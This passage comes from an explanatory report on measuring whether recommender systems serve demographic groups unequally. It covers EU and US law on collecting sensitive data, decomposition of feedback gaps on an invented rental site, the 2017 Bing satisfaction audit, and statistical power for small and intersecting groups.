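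That result is weaker evidence of equal service than it sounds. Imprecise race estimates make real differences look smaller, and the margins of error did not account for mistakes in those estimates. LinkedIn also left out residents of some states because of local privacy laws, and members can opt out in their settings. Every group scored below 80% of the system's overall average, which suggests that the people in the test differed from the product's users as a whole. Osoba and colleagues think the excluded locations are the most likely reason.

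Airbnb has an outside partner estimate perceived race, as Badrinarayanan and colleagues describe. The company encrypts the data it exchanges with the partner and applies two rules to the records. The first, k-anonymity, makes each person's record look the same as several others'. The second, p-sensitivity, requires each set of matching records to contain several values of the sensitive attribute, because if everyone in a set had the same race, knowing that someone was in it would reveal that person's race. Airbnb measures booking acceptance for groups rather than individuals. Meta also uses outside facilitators when it measures how its advertisements reach different races, but it estimates race from surnames and locations and adds noise to the totals.

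### European law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives extra protection to "special categories" of personal data. These include racial or ethnic origin, religious beliefs, health and sexual orientation, according to the notes to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a*. Gender and family status are not special categories, so a platform can process them under the GDPR's ordinary rules, which still require a legal basis and a specific purpose. To process race, it also needs an exception, such as the user's explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

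The EU's AI Act provides an exception of the second kind, and lawmakers widened it in 2026. Article 10(5) of the original Act allowed only the providers of "high-risk" AI systems to use special-category data to find and correct bias. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) deleted that paragraph and inserted Article 4a, which extends the permission to companies that develop or use other AI systems. The change took effect on 27 July 2026, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*. The Act's definition of an AI system covers software that infers how to generate "recommendations", as Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows, so an ordinary recommender can qualify. The platform must meet all of these conditions:

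- The processing is strictly necessary to deal with bias that is likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination.
- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- The platform pseudonymises and secures the data, and it controls and documents who has access.
- No other party receives the data or gains access to it.
- The platform deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
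- Its records explain why it needed the data.

A job site that suspects its recommender of steering ethnic minorities away from good vacancies has a plausible case under the first condition. A music service that wants to know whether all groups like its playlists equally has a much weaker case. The ban on access by others also seems to rule out sending race data to an outside partner, as Airbnb does in the United States. Regular monitoring is hard to reconcile with the duty to delete, though a platform could collect new labels for each audit.

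Article 4a explicitly creates no duty to look for bias. Providers of high-risk systems, which include many recruitment tools, have that duty under Article 10, but the 2026 amendments postponed the rules for those systems. The Digital Services Act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess systemic risks every year, including effects on fundamental rights such as non-discrimination. They must also consider how their recommender systems contribute to these risks. The Act does not require them to compare feedback rates between groups, but a comparison could provide evidence for the assessment.

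### American law

According to Financial Services Perspectives, the Fair Housing Act bars those who sell, let or finance homes from treating people worse because of a disability, their sex, religion, race, colour or national origin, or because they have children. Federal employment law, mainly Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, covers race and sex, including pregnancy, but has no general protection for parents. How hiring law applies to online recruitment is less settled. Behzad and colleagues cite the lawsuit *Mobley v. Workday* as an example of this uncertainty.

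The current dispute is about disparate impact, the principle that a practice can be unlawful if it disproportionately harms a protected group without adequate justification, even if nobody intended to discriminate. A recommender that learned from past clicks to show parents fewer homes would be an obvious candidate for such a claim. The Supreme Court confirmed in 2015 that people can bring disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act (NCSHA, *HUD Proposes Rescission of Disparate Impact Rule*). The US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) set out a test for these claims in 2013, and HUD (2023) reinstated it after an attempt to change it.

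Federal policy then reversed. Executive Order 14281, issued in April 2025, directs agencies to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible, according to Orrick's *HUD moves to eliminate disparate impact rules under Fair Housing Act* (2026). In January, HUD (2026) proposed to remove its disparate-impact regulations and leave the question to the courts. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *HUD Proposes to Rescind Fair Housing Act Disparate Impact Regulations* (2026) points out that HUD did not argue that disparate-impact claims are invalid. Rescinding the regulations would remove HUD's test but could not overturn the 2015 decision.

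Other departments have gone further under Title VI, the law against discrimination by organisations that receive federal money. The Justice Department removed its disparate-impact provisions in December 2025, according to the National Apartment Association's *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability*. ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026) reports that the Education Department did the same in July 2026, and KFF's *HHS's Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) describes a similar final rule from the health department. These changes matter less to a commercial platform that receives no federal money.

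In employment, Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, so an executive order cannot repeal it, though federal agencies can stop enforcing it. Private plaintiffs and states can still sue. According to the National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA, 2026), fourteen state attorneys general said in guidance issued in September 2026 that federal and state civil rights protections in housing, lending and employment remain enforceable and that they would continue to enforce them.

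None of these laws sets a permitted size for a feedback gap. If parents hide more listings than other renters, an investigation might find that the site was withholding family homes from them, but the gap alone doesn't prove that they lost access to housing.

### The dispute over collecting sensitive data

Supporters of collecting group labels argue that a company cannot correct a disparity it cannot see. Osoba and colleagues say that abandoning measurement by race would leave important biases undetected. EU lawmakers accepted a similar argument in Article 4a, which describes bias detection as a substantial public interest because it protects people from discrimination.

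Collecting group labels can harm the people it is supposed to protect. Osoba and colleagues themselves list the dangers: someone may identify individuals from supposedly anonymous results, a company may reuse the labels to discriminate, and users may lose trust in the service. These risks grow as the company collects more data and keeps it longer. The company also has a selfish reason to avoid collecting labels, since a record of unequal results could increase its legal exposure. In *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems*, van Bekkum (2024) treats the legal problem as a clash between non-discrimination law, which encourages companies to know which groups their users belong to, and data protection law, which discourages it.

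In a joint opinion of 20 January, summarised by the National Law Review, Europe's data protection authorities called for the 2026 amendment, then still a proposal, to have a clearly limited scope and strong safeguards. According to Mondaq, they wanted to allow the processing only where it was strictly necessary and the risk of harm from bias was sufficiently serious.

Much of the disagreement therefore depends on what is at stake in a particular product. The argument for collecting race data is strong when a recommender influences who finds a job or a home, and weak when it chooses songs. Estimating race from names avoids an intrusive question, but it includes people who never chose to disclose their race, unless they find the opt-out. Although encryption reduces the risk of exposure, LinkedIn's testing costs were at least ten times those of a comparable system run by one team. A smaller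 site could survey volunteers, calculate the group totals and delete the answers, provided it treated the result as evidence about those volunteers and not about all its users.

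## Does a feedback gap mean that a group is served worse?

On the invented rental site, households with children save or enquire about 6.8% of the listings they see, compared with 8.0% for other households, and hide 1.5%, compared with 1.0%. Even if every group label is correct and the gaps are too large to be due to chance, they have four possible explanations.

| Cause | How it could arise on the rental site |
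|---|---|
| Worse recommendations | The model has little data on parents, so it picks the wrong homes for them from those available. |
| Different needs or contexts | Parents need more bedrooms, and few large homes are affordable. |
| Different habits of reacting | Parents like the listings as much as anyone, but they press the hide button more readily. |
| Different items shown | The site shows parents mostly large homes, which all kinds of users like less. |

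One of these causes can lead to another. *Transparency, Privacy, and Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2024) summarises research on popularity bias, recommenders' tendency to favour items that are already popular. Users with the least interest in popular items got the worst recommendations, and the bias affected women and men differently. Here unusual tastes led to worse service, so an auditor can't dismiss a gap just because the group wants different things.

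### Habits of rating, clicking and complaining

If people rarely hide things they like, a group's hide rate is roughly

- the share of impressions the group dislikes × the share of disliked impressions it hides

Suppose parents and other users each dislike 5% of the listings they see, but parents hide 30% of the ones they dislike and others hide 20%. Parents then hide 1.5% of their listings and others hide 1.0%. The same hide rates would result if both groups hid 20% of the listings they disliked, but parents disliked 7.5% of their listings and others disliked 5%. The site serves parents worse only in the second case, and an auditor who sees only the hide rates can't tell which case is true.

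Much of the evidence that groups differ in these habits comes from reviews and complaints. Bayerl, Dover and colleagues (2025), in *Gender rating gap in online reviews*, analysed 1.2 billion observations from five review platforms and found that women give higher ratings than men on average. The difference is about 0.1 stars on a five-point scale (Xinhua, *Women tend to give more favorable online review ratings compared to men*, 2024). The researchers also ran two lab studies with more than 1,100 people each, and suggest that women and men generally do not differ in their actual opinions. They explain in *Behind-the-Paper* that satisfied women and men are about equally likely to post a review, but dissatisfied women are less likely to post one than dissatisfied men.

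If women also held back dislikes on a feed, they would have a lower negative feedback rate than equally unhappy men, and an auditor might conclude that the feed suited women better. The pattern may not carry over, though. Bayerl and colleagues think women hold back negative reviews because they worry about social consequences, and pressing "hide" is private, unlike posting a review.

Complaints allow a more direct test, because researchers can sometimes find out who had something to complain about. Raval (2018), in *Whose Voice Do We Hear in the Marketplace?*, used nine cases in which American authorities had taken action against a company, mostly for fraud. For each case, Raval compared the list of affected customers with the complaints about the company, by postal area. The number of complaints relative to victims falls by 61% as the share of Black residents in an area rises from 0% to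 100%, and by 43% for the same rise in the share of Hispanic residents. The pattern also appeared in cases where victims had lost thousands of dollars and had a strong reason to find out how to complain, so Raval doubts that lack of information explains it and considers lower social trust more likely.

Raw complaint counts can therefore be badly misleading. In 2015, heavily Black areas complained only slightly more per person than areas with few Black residents. After Raval gave more weight to complaints from areas that tend not to complain, the estimated rate of victimisation in heavily Black areas was more than three times as high. Raval found in a separate working paper that heavily Hispanic areas complain less per person than others. A company that relied on raw counts would think it was treating those customers well. These figures are for areas, so they do not show how any individual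 behaves.

City services show similar differences. *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (2022) estimates how often New York residents report a problem once it exists. The rate was three times as high in downtown Manhattan as in Queens, even after allowing for the type of incident. *Equity in 311 Reporting* (2017), a study of complaints about heating and hot water in New York, found that neighbourhoods that over-reported had higher incomes and larger shares of women, elderly people, and white and Asian residents. Neighbourhoods with more women complained more in that study, although women seem less willing to post a bad review. Reporting habits probably depend on the channel, so a correction factor from one service is unlikely to suit another.

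Clicking habits also vary with age. *Soft Frequency Capping for Improved Ad Click Prediction in Yahoo Gemini Native* (2023) found in Yahoo's advertising logs that users' click rates fell after they had seen the same campaign five times. The fall was more than twice as large among people aged 50 to 60 as among people aged 20 to 30. Users whose gender Yahoo did not know tolerated repetition much better than other users, so people without a group label may have different habits from people with one.

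*Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024) reports an experiment on how people change their behaviour to influence what a recommender shows them later. An incentive to influence later recommendations led participants over 35 to give 4.4 more likes and dislikes and younger participants to give 2.7 more, but the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. The exploratory results suggest that younger people may rely more on how long they spend on an item to influence recommendations. If so, an audit of likes and dislikes could rank the same age groups differently from an audit of viewing time.

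A platform could adapt Raval's method by finding items that nearly everyone should dislike. On the rental site, these might be already-rented flats that the site still recommends by mistake. If parents hide 30% of these and other users hide 20%, dividing each group's overall hide rate by its rate for these flats gives 1.5% ÷ 0.30 = 5% for parents and 1.0% ÷ 0.20 = 5% for other users. The two groups would seem to dislike the same share of their listings. This assumes that people are as likely to hide an unavailable flat as an unsuitable one, which may not be true.

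### How much of the gap comes from the mix of items

The groups on the rental site also see different mixes of homes. Small flats make up 50% of impressions for households without children and 20% for households with children. The rest are large homes. Suppose that, for each type of home, both groups save or enquire at the same rate.

| | Small flats | Large homes |
|---|---|---|
| Share of impressions, without children | 50% | 50% |
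| Share of impressions, with children | 20% | 80% |
| Positive feedback rate, both groups | 10% | 6% |
| Hide rate, without children | 0.4% | 1.6% |

Type of home is therefore a confounder. The overall positive rates are

- without children: 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 6% = 8.0%
- with children: 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 6% = 6.8%

These are exactly the rates in the original example, so the mix of homes explains the whole positive gap of 1.2 points. For hides, the auditor can calculate what would happen if households with children hid each type as often as other households do:

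- without children: 0.5 × 0.4% + 0.5 × 1.6% = 1.0%
- with children, at the same rates: 0.2 × 0.4% + 0.8 × 1.6% = 1.36%

Households with children hid 1.5% of impressions. The mix explains 0.36 points of the 0.5-point gap, but not the remaining 0.14 points, which amount to 56 hides in 40,000 impressions.

In general, let *w* be the share of a group's impressions that belong to type *k*, and *r* the group's feedback rate for that type. The gap between groups A and B is

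- gap = Σ (*w_Ak* − *w_Bk*) × *r_Bk* + Σ *w_Ak* × (*r_Ak* − *r_Bk*)

where Σ means adding up over all the types. The first sum is the part due to the mix, and the second is the like-for-like part. Social scientists have long used this kind of calculation, under the name Kitagawa-Blinder-Oaxaca decomposition, to study differences such as pay gaps. It is only arithmetic, though. Yu and Elwert (2023), in *Nonparametric Causal Decomposition of Group Disparities*, stress that the standard version doesn't answer a causal question unless further assumptions hold.

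The like-for-like part also depends on which mix the auditor uses. The formula above uses group A's mix, but group A may see some items that group B never sees, which leaves no rate to compare. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) avoids this by comparing results over a shared distribution, which covers only cases that occur in both populations. Hsu, DiCiccio and colleagues (2024), in *From Models to Systems*, apply the idea to recommenders, in work done largely at LinkedIn. They give each type of user a weight proportional to

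- (share in group A × share in group B) ÷ (share in group A + share in group B)

A type gets a small weight if it is rare in either group. Applied to types of home, the same formula gives a shared mix of about 32% small flats and 68% large homes. Suppose all 56 unexplained hides were of large homes, so that households with children hid 1.78% of large homes instead of 1.6%. At the shared mix, the like-for-like gap is 0.12 points instead of 0.14. The other 0.38 points come from the difference between each group's own mix and the shared one. The conclusion is much the same here, but it can change when the groups overlap less.

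A like-for-like total of zero can still hide differences that cancel out. Households with children would also have a positive rate of 6.8% if they saved 12% of small flats and 5.5% of large homes, because 0.2 × 12 + 0.8 × 5.5 = 6.8. They would then do worse than other households on large homes, the type they see most, and better on small flats. *Hidden Disparities in Ranking* (Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon, 2026) describes the same problem on job sites, where a ranking might favour one group for administrative posts and another for managerial ones. The paper proposes requiring equal quality within each category, where quality means how prominently a ranking places the items a user is interested in, compared with an ideal ranking.

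### When a control hides the harm

Although the mix explains the whole positive gap, the site's managers can't yet conclude that the recommender treats parents fairly. They don't know why parents see so many large homes or why people like those listings less.

The 80% share may reflect what parents asked for, if they set a filter for three bedrooms. But the site may have inferred that they wanted large homes when many would have preferred a cheaper flat near a school. The calculation gives the same result in both cases, even though the second is a fault in the recommender.

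Large homes may get fewer saves because few good ones are on the market, or because the recommender is bad at finding them. Hsu and colleagues point to retrieval, the early stage that gathers candidates for the main models to rank. If retrieval finds worse candidates for one group, a gap remains even when every later stage works perfectly. Suppose retrieval on the rental site favours listings with many clicks, and most clicks come from people looking for small flats. Good family homes might never reach the ranking stage. Parents and users without children would then save large homes at the same rate, since both would see poor ones, but parents would be affected more because they see more large homes.

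If the site improved its recommendations of large homes until users saved 8% of them, the positive rate would rise to 8.4% for households with children and 9.0% for others. Both groups would gain, and the gap would fall by half. Taturyan and colleagues require equality and also set a quality target for each category, so that equally poor rankings do not pass.

The literature on discrimination distinguishes two opposite mistakes. Omitted-variable bias occurs when an analyst leaves out a relevant difference between groups, such as the number of bedrooms they need. Included-variable bias occurs when the analyst controls for something that is itself part of the unfair treatment. *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the second mistake with *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, a 1971 US Supreme Court case. The company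 required a high school diploma for promotion, which excluded most of its Black workers and had little to do with the job. An analyst who compared Black and white workers, but included only those with diplomas, would have missed the harm because the diploma rule caused it. Similarly, comparing mortgage applicants from the same neighbourhood would conceal redlining, in which lenders refused mortgages in minority neighbourhoods.

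Jung and colleagues propose controlling only for what would justify the decision. They tested this on 2.2 million police stops of pedestrians in New York. They estimated each person's chance of carrying a weapon from all the available information, then compared search rates for people with the same estimated chance. Police searched Black and Hispanic people more often than white people at the same estimated risk, and the disparity was substantially larger than in an ordinary analysis that controlled for every recorded factor.

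For a recommender, this suggests controlling for what users bring, such as the number of bedrooms they asked for, their budget or the week they searched. The auditor should be much more careful about controlling for what the platform decides, such as which listings it showed and in what order. A useful control for the rental site might be the number of available homes that meet each household's stated requirements. If parents hid more listings than other users with just as many suitable homes, scarcity would not explain the difference well. It is best to report the gap both with and without controls, because families experience the whole gap, whatever its cause, while the adjusted figure helps investigators find that cause.

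Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) give a general version of the calculation for prediction models in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*. They weight the whole population so that its mix of contexts matches the group's, then subtract the weighted average from the group's actual average. In the rental example, weighting everyone's impressions to 20% small flats and 80% large homes gives a hide rate of about 1.37%, which leaves a difference of 0.13 percentage points.

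Pfohl and colleagues tested their method on US census data, with models that made predictions about people from different racial and ethnic groups. People's recorded characteristics explained the differences in performance between groups fairly well when the model predicted whether someone earned over $50,000, but generally did not when it predicted who had public health insurance. The researchers warn that the method can mislead when a model is poor. If a model that ignores group membership predicts very badly for a certain kind of case, a group with more of those cases will get worse predictions, and the method will still attribute the difference to its mix of cases. They recommend publishing controlled and uncontrolled results together.

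Controls can also hide a real gap if they nearly identify the group. Suppose the auditor controls for whether someone has searched by school catchment area, and almost only parents do this. Weighting the population to match parents then leaves mostly parents, so the audit compares parents with themselves and will show little or no gap even if the site serves them badly.

### The 2017 audit of Bing

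Mehrotra and colleagues faced all these problems when they audited Bing for differences in satisfaction by age and gender. They randomly sampled American users who searched in English on desktops and laptops during two weeks in February 2016. After removing bots and queries not typed by hand, they had 32 million impressions from 4 million users and 16 million distinct queries.

The users had reported their age and gender when they registered. About 51% were men. In the sample, 45% were aged 55 to 74, 41% were 35 to 54, 13% were 18 to 34, and under 1% were younger than 18. To check the reported age and gender, the researchers predicted both from each user's searches and discarded anyone whose prediction did not match. This probably removed some false answers, but it also removed people who search unlike others in their group, and the engine may serve those people worst.

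The audit used four measures of behaviour:

- graded utility, an estimate of satisfaction based on the outcome of a search and the effort it took
- reformulation rate, the share of queries that the user went on to reword, which suggests dissatisfaction
- page click count, the number of clicks on a results page
- successful click count, the number of clicks that pass the 30-second test

Before any adjustment, older users did much better than younger users on all four measures, while women and men scored about the same. But the age groups searched for different things. About 30% of older people's queries were navigational, meaning the user wanted a particular website, compared with 13% of younger people's. Younger people also typed rare queries more often, and these are harder to answer. The researchers therefore tried three ways of separating satisfaction from these differences.

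#### Matching identical searches

The first method compares people who did almost exactly the same thing. The researchers kept only navigational queries with at least ten impressions from every group. For each query, they found the result on which most users ended their search successfully and kept only the searches that ended there, to make sure that users had wanted the same thing. Finally, they kept only searches in which users had seen the same results page, up to the first eight results. That left 1.2 million impressions, less than 4% of the total, from 617,000 users and 19,000 queries. They then compared the groups' scores, again giving each query equal weight.

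After matching, the differences between age groups were much smaller than in the raw data, and gender still made no visible difference. Mehrotra and colleagues concluded that the raw age gap was unlikely to reflect real differences in satisfaction. They argued that if Bing were systematically failing younger users, the gap would have remained after matching.

A weakness of that argument is that the method keeps only searches that ended successfully on the most popular result, which excludes the searches in which Bing failed. Younger people's searches could have failed twice as often without the matched data showing it. Navigational queries are also the easiest kind, and because the method requires identical results pages, it can't detect harm that comes from showing groups different results. The matched comparison is good evidence that age groups behave similarly when a simple search works,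 but weak evidence that Bing serves them equally well overall.

#### Modelling topic and difficulty

The second method uses a statistical model, so it doesn't have to discard unusual queries. The researchers fitted it to a random sample of 1.4 million impressions, separately for each measure. It has two levels:

- expected value of the measure = *f*⁻¹(*α* + *β* × difficulty of the query)
- *α* = overall level + age effect + gender effect + topic effect + effect of that particular combination

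The slope *β*, which describes how fast satisfaction falls as queries get harder, has the same structure as *α*. The function *f*⁻¹ keeps predictions in a possible range, such as 0 to 1 for the reformulation rate. The model also assumes that the effects cluster around zero, which makes extreme estimates less likely and helps with small groups.

A query might look difficult only because the young people who type it tend to be less satisfied in general. To keep a group's general level of satisfaction from influencing the difficulty estimate, the researchers ranked the queries by graded utility within each group and then averaged each query's position across the groups.

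Gender again had little effect. Older users scored slightly higher than younger ones on all four measures for queries of the same topic and difficulty, particularly when the queries were hard. However, the model does not account for differences in what people want when they type the same query.

#### Comparing pairs of searches

The third method ignores absolute scores. The researchers selected about 62,000 queries and drew 2.7 billion pairs of impressions, each pair from the same query. They then decided which user in a pair had been more satisfied by going through these rules in order:

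1. If only one user reworded the query, the other was more satisfied.
2. If graded utility, which runs from −1 to 1, differed by more than 0.4, the user with the higher value was more satisfied.
3. If one user had at least three more successful clicks, that user was more satisfied.
4. If one user led by more than 0.2 in graded utility and by at least two successful clicks, that user was more satisfied.
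5. Otherwise, the pair received no label.

The thresholds are deliberately high. The researchers took the largest difference between demographic groups that their second method had estimated, and multiplied it by 2.5. A difference that large was unlikely to come from habits alone. They then modelled the labels:

- probability that user *i* is more satisfied than user *j* = *f*⁻¹(overall level + age effects of *i* and *j* + gender effects of *i* and *j* + effect of the combination)

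The model gave the older user in a pair a higher probability of being the more satisfied one, especially when the ages were further apart. But all the probabilities were close to 50%, so the difference was small, and gender had little effect. The first rule is less cautious than the others because it has no margin. If younger people reword queries more readily even when the results are reasonable, the rule will wrongly count them as less satisfied.

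#### What the three methods showed

| Method | Data | Held constant | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching | 1.2 million impressions | Query, results page and final result | Leaves out failed searches and rare queries |
| Statistical model | 1.4 million impressions | Topic and difficulty | Cannot tell whether users wanted the same thing |
| Pairs | 2.7 billion pairs | Query | Ignores small differences and partly depends on rewording habits |

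Mehrotra and colleagues concluded that older users appeared slightly more satisfied, but did not claim that Bing served them better. Two of the measures depend on viewing time, and older people may read more slowly. The researchers were more confident about gender, since none of the methods found a notable difference between men and women.

They also applied the third method to a competing search engine, using only click data from one week in November 2011, collected from a panel of volunteers by the analytics company comScore. The same slight age trend appeared. Because two companies had developed the engines independently, the researchers thought the trend probably came from unmeasured differences between age groups. This is plausible, but both engines may also have been worse at the kinds of query that younger people type.

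Auditors could use similar methods on a feed. Matching on the rental site would mean comparing how parents and other users react to the same listing in the same position. This would remove differences in what the groups saw, so it could not show whether the site was keeping the best homes from parents.

### Asking users and running experiments

Logs alone often can't show what caused a gap, so the platform may need to collect new evidence. It could ask a random sample of each group about a random selection of their impressions, including ones that drew no reaction. The answers would show how many listings each group disliked and how many of those it hid, which are the two parts of the hide rate. The questions should be concrete, such as whether a home had enough bedrooms or was within budget, because a star rating could bring back the differences in habit that Bayerl and colleagues found.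 Response rates are a serious obstacle, as Kuaishou's survey showed.

An auditor can also change the recommendations and see what happens. *A Unified Causal Framework for Auditing Recommender Systems for Ethical Concerns* (Sharma, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) divides audit measures into three classes. Associational measures, such as a raw feedback gap, describe how recommendations and feedback occur together under the current system. Interventional measures describe what happens when someone changes part of the system. Counterfactual measures describe what would have happened to a particular user if something had been different, which is usually very hard to establish. An auditor needs an interventional measure to find out whether the recommender causes a gap.

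The rental site could randomly give half of each group a new version that searches harder for family homes. Suppose the hide rate for households with children is 1.5% with the old version and 1.1% with the new one, while the rate for other households is 1.0% with both. Parents in the two halves have the same needs and habits on average, so these can't explain the difference, and the old version was serving parents worse than it could have.

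If the new version makes no difference, the result is harder to interpret, because the new version may be no better than the old one. Differences in feedback habits can also distort comparisons of how much each group gained. If a change halves the share of listings that each group dislikes, a group that rarely uses the hide button will show a smaller fall in percentage points. Its hide rate will still halve, so ratios are more informative here.

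Experiments can also test how the system weights different reactions. Hsu and colleagues imagine a job site on which one group wants jobs that sound attractive and another wants jobs that fit its background. The site predicts clicks and applications accurately for both groups, but it combines these predictions using the same weights for everyone, which tends to suit the majority. Checking each model's accuracy would not reveal this problem. Testing different weights on randomly chosen users could show whether the smaller group responds better to another combination. The argument is still mainly theoretical, because they tested their framework on public and synthetic data with simulated preferences, not on LinkedIn's users.

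When a gap involves a specific feature, Yu and Elwert's method can divide it further. Their example is the effect of college on the difference in income between people from rich and poor families, but the same formula could apply to a bedroom filter on the rental site. It divides the gap between an advantaged group A and a disadvantaged group B into four parts:

- baseline: the gap that would exist if nobody used the feature
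- prevalence: (share of A using it − share of B using it) × average effect in B
- effect: share of A using it × (average effect in A − average effect in B)
- selection: how strongly use goes together with benefit in A, minus the same quantity in B

Yu and Elwert measure selection by the covariance between whether people use the feature and how much they would benefit from it. The covariance is positive when people who would benefit more are more likely to use the feature.

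Suppose every household sees the same number of listings and, without the filter, households without children would save 7.0% of them and households with children 6.2%. The filter would raise the save rate by 2 points for the average household without children and by 3 points for the average household with children. But 40% of households without children use it, compared with 20% of households with children. Among households without children, those who gain most are more likely to switch it on, which adds 0.2 points to the group's overall rate. Households with children show no such tendency.

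| Part of the gap | Calculation | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 7.0 − 6.2 | 0.8 |
| Prevalence | (0.4 − 0.2) × 3 | 0.6 |
| Effect | 0.4 × (2 − 3) | −0.4 |
| Selection | 0.2 − 0 | 0.2 |
| Total | 8.0 − 6.8 | 1.2 |

Comparing households that use the filter with those that don't could give the wrong figures, because the two may differ in other ways. The site could get reliable figures by randomly dividing the households in each group into three sets. It would turn the filter on for the first set, remove it for the second and let the third choose as usual. The first two sets would provide the baseline and the filter's average effect. The third would show how many households use the filter and whether those that benefit most are the ones that find it.

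## How large must a gap be, and on how much data, to justify an alert?

In the rental example, households with children hid 1.5% of the listings they saw and other households hid 1.0%. These rates would vary slightly from month to month even if nobody changed the recommender. A gap justifies an alert if it is larger than chance would normally produce and large enough to matter to users. A platform's ability to detect such a gap depends mainly on how many people are in the smaller group.

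### Standard errors in the rental example

The standard error of a rate is the typical distance between the measured rate and the group's long-run rate. If impressions were independent of one another, it would be

- standard error = √(*p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

where *p* is the rate and *n* is the number of impressions. The 2,000 households with children saw 40,000 listings, so the standard error is about 0.13 points for their positive rate and 0.06 points for their hide rate. The other households saw 25 times as many listings, so their rates add very little uncertainty to the gaps.

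In practice, impressions from the same household are not independent. Six hides by one irritated family are weaker evidence about the whole group than six hides by six families. This effect, called clustering, multiplies the variance (the square of the standard error) by

- 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

where *m* is the number of impressions per user and *ρ* is the correlation between reactions by the same user. With 20 impressions per user and a correlation of 0.1, the variance rises 2.9 times. The standard errors rise by the square root of that, to 0.21 points for the positive rate and 0.10 for the hide rate.

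Both gaps are still far too large to be due to chance. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the measured gap. It runs from −1.6 to −0.8 points for the positive rate and from 0.3 to 0.7 points for the hide rate.

Clustering increases the variance more when a few users are very active. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that 400 of the households see 60 listings each and 1,600 see 10. The right value of *m* is then the average weighted by impressions, which is 40, and the variance is 4.9 times what it would be without clustering.

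An auditor can use the bootstrap to avoid guessing the correlation. A computer draws users at random from the log, with repeats allowed, until it has as many as the original group. It includes all of each drawn user's impressions, recalculates the gap and repeats the process perhaps a thousand times. The spread of these gaps estimates the standard error. Drawing individual impressions instead of users would ignore the clustering and make the gap look more certain than it is.

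### How much data an audit needs

Before an audit, the same arithmetic shows how small a gap it could find. By the usual standard, a test should raise a false alarm no more than 5% of the time when there is no gap, and should detect a gap of a chosen size 80% of the time. The second figure is the test's power. If the comparison group is so large that its rate is practically certain, then

- impressions needed = (1.96 + 0.84)² × *p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *d*²

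where *p* is the smaller group's true rate and *d* is the gap. The 1.96 corresponds to the 5% and the 0.84 to the 80%. To detect a rise in the hide rate from 1.0% to 1.2%, the site needs 7.84 × 0.012 × 0.988 ÷ 0.002², or about 23,000 independent impressions. Clustering multiplies that by 2.9, which at 20 impressions each comes to roughly 3,400 users.

| Hide rate to detect, against 1.0% | Independent impressions | Users, with clustering |
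|---|---|---|
| 1.1% | 85,000 | 12,400 |
| 1.2% | 23,000 | 3,400 |
| 1.5% | 4,600 | 670 |
| 2.0% | 1,500 | 220 |

Halving the gap roughly quadruples the data required. With its 2,000 households with children, the rental site could reliably detect a hide rate of about 1.3%, but it would often miss one of 1.2%. Detecting 1.2% would take about 43,000 independent impressions from each group if the two groups were the same size. If wrong group labels shrink the measured gap to 0.43 of its true size, as in the earlier example, the audit needs about five times as much data.

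These formulas rely on an approximation that fails when counts are small. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) uses the approximation only if there are at least 30 favourable and 30 unfavourable outcomes both inside and outside the group. Otherwise, it simulates many pairs of rates that are plausible given the counts and reports the range that contains 95% of the simulated gaps. Its tests assume that observations are independent, which fits data with one decision per person better than a log with repeated impressions per user.

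A group can be too small for any result to show that it is disadvantaged. Ferrara and colleagues calculate that if 90% of all people receive an unfavourable decision, a group needs at least 35 members, all of them refused, before a test can show a disadvantage. By similar reasoning, if users save 8% of listings overall, a group with fewer than about 45 independent impressions cannot have a significantly low save rate, even if it saves nothing.

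### Small and intersecting groups

Groups shrink quickly when an auditor combines attributes. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues, 2024) gives a European example in which three yes-or-no attributes, three genders, nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities produce 2,592 groups. In *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024), a sample of 5,000 hospital patients included 2,689 women and 620 women over 80, but only six Hispanic women over 80. Nearly half of the 32 combinations of gender, age and race had fewer than 25 patients. Analysts often drop such groups or merge them into a category called "other".

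Suppose 60 of the rental site's households with children belong to one ethnic minority. Together they see 1,200 listings, and the standard error of their hide rate is about 0.6 points, which is larger than the 0.5-point gap the site is looking for.

Clustering limits how much the site would gain by waiting for more data. If it doubled the period so that each of its 2,000 households with children saw 40 listings, the 80,000 impressions would carry as much information as about 16,300 independent ones. The original 40,000 were equivalent to 13,800, so doubling the wait would add only 18% more information. With a correlation of 0.1 within households, a household can never contribute more than the equivalent of ten independent impressions. The standard error for the 60 minority households would therefore stay above about 0.5 points however long the site waited, unless new households joined.

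The site could instead merge the minority with similar groups. This makes the estimate more precise, but differences between the groups can cancel out. If one group hides 2.5% of its listings and an equally large one hides 0.5%, the merged rate is 1.5%, which understates how badly the first group is doing. The auditor should decide which groups to merge before seeing their rates, based on similarities such as looking for homes in the same areas.

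A survey can work better because each answer tells the site more than the fact that a household did not hide a listing. The site could invite all 60 minority households and a random 2,000 of the others, and ask each whether a randomly chosen listing had suited them. Inviting a small group at a higher rate is called oversampling, and the site would have to weight the answers to estimate an overall average. Because unsuitable listings are far more common than hidden ones, the site could reliably detect a difference as large as 58% unsuitable against 40% if all 60 households replied, but many probably would not.

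### Why many small groups look more unequal than they are

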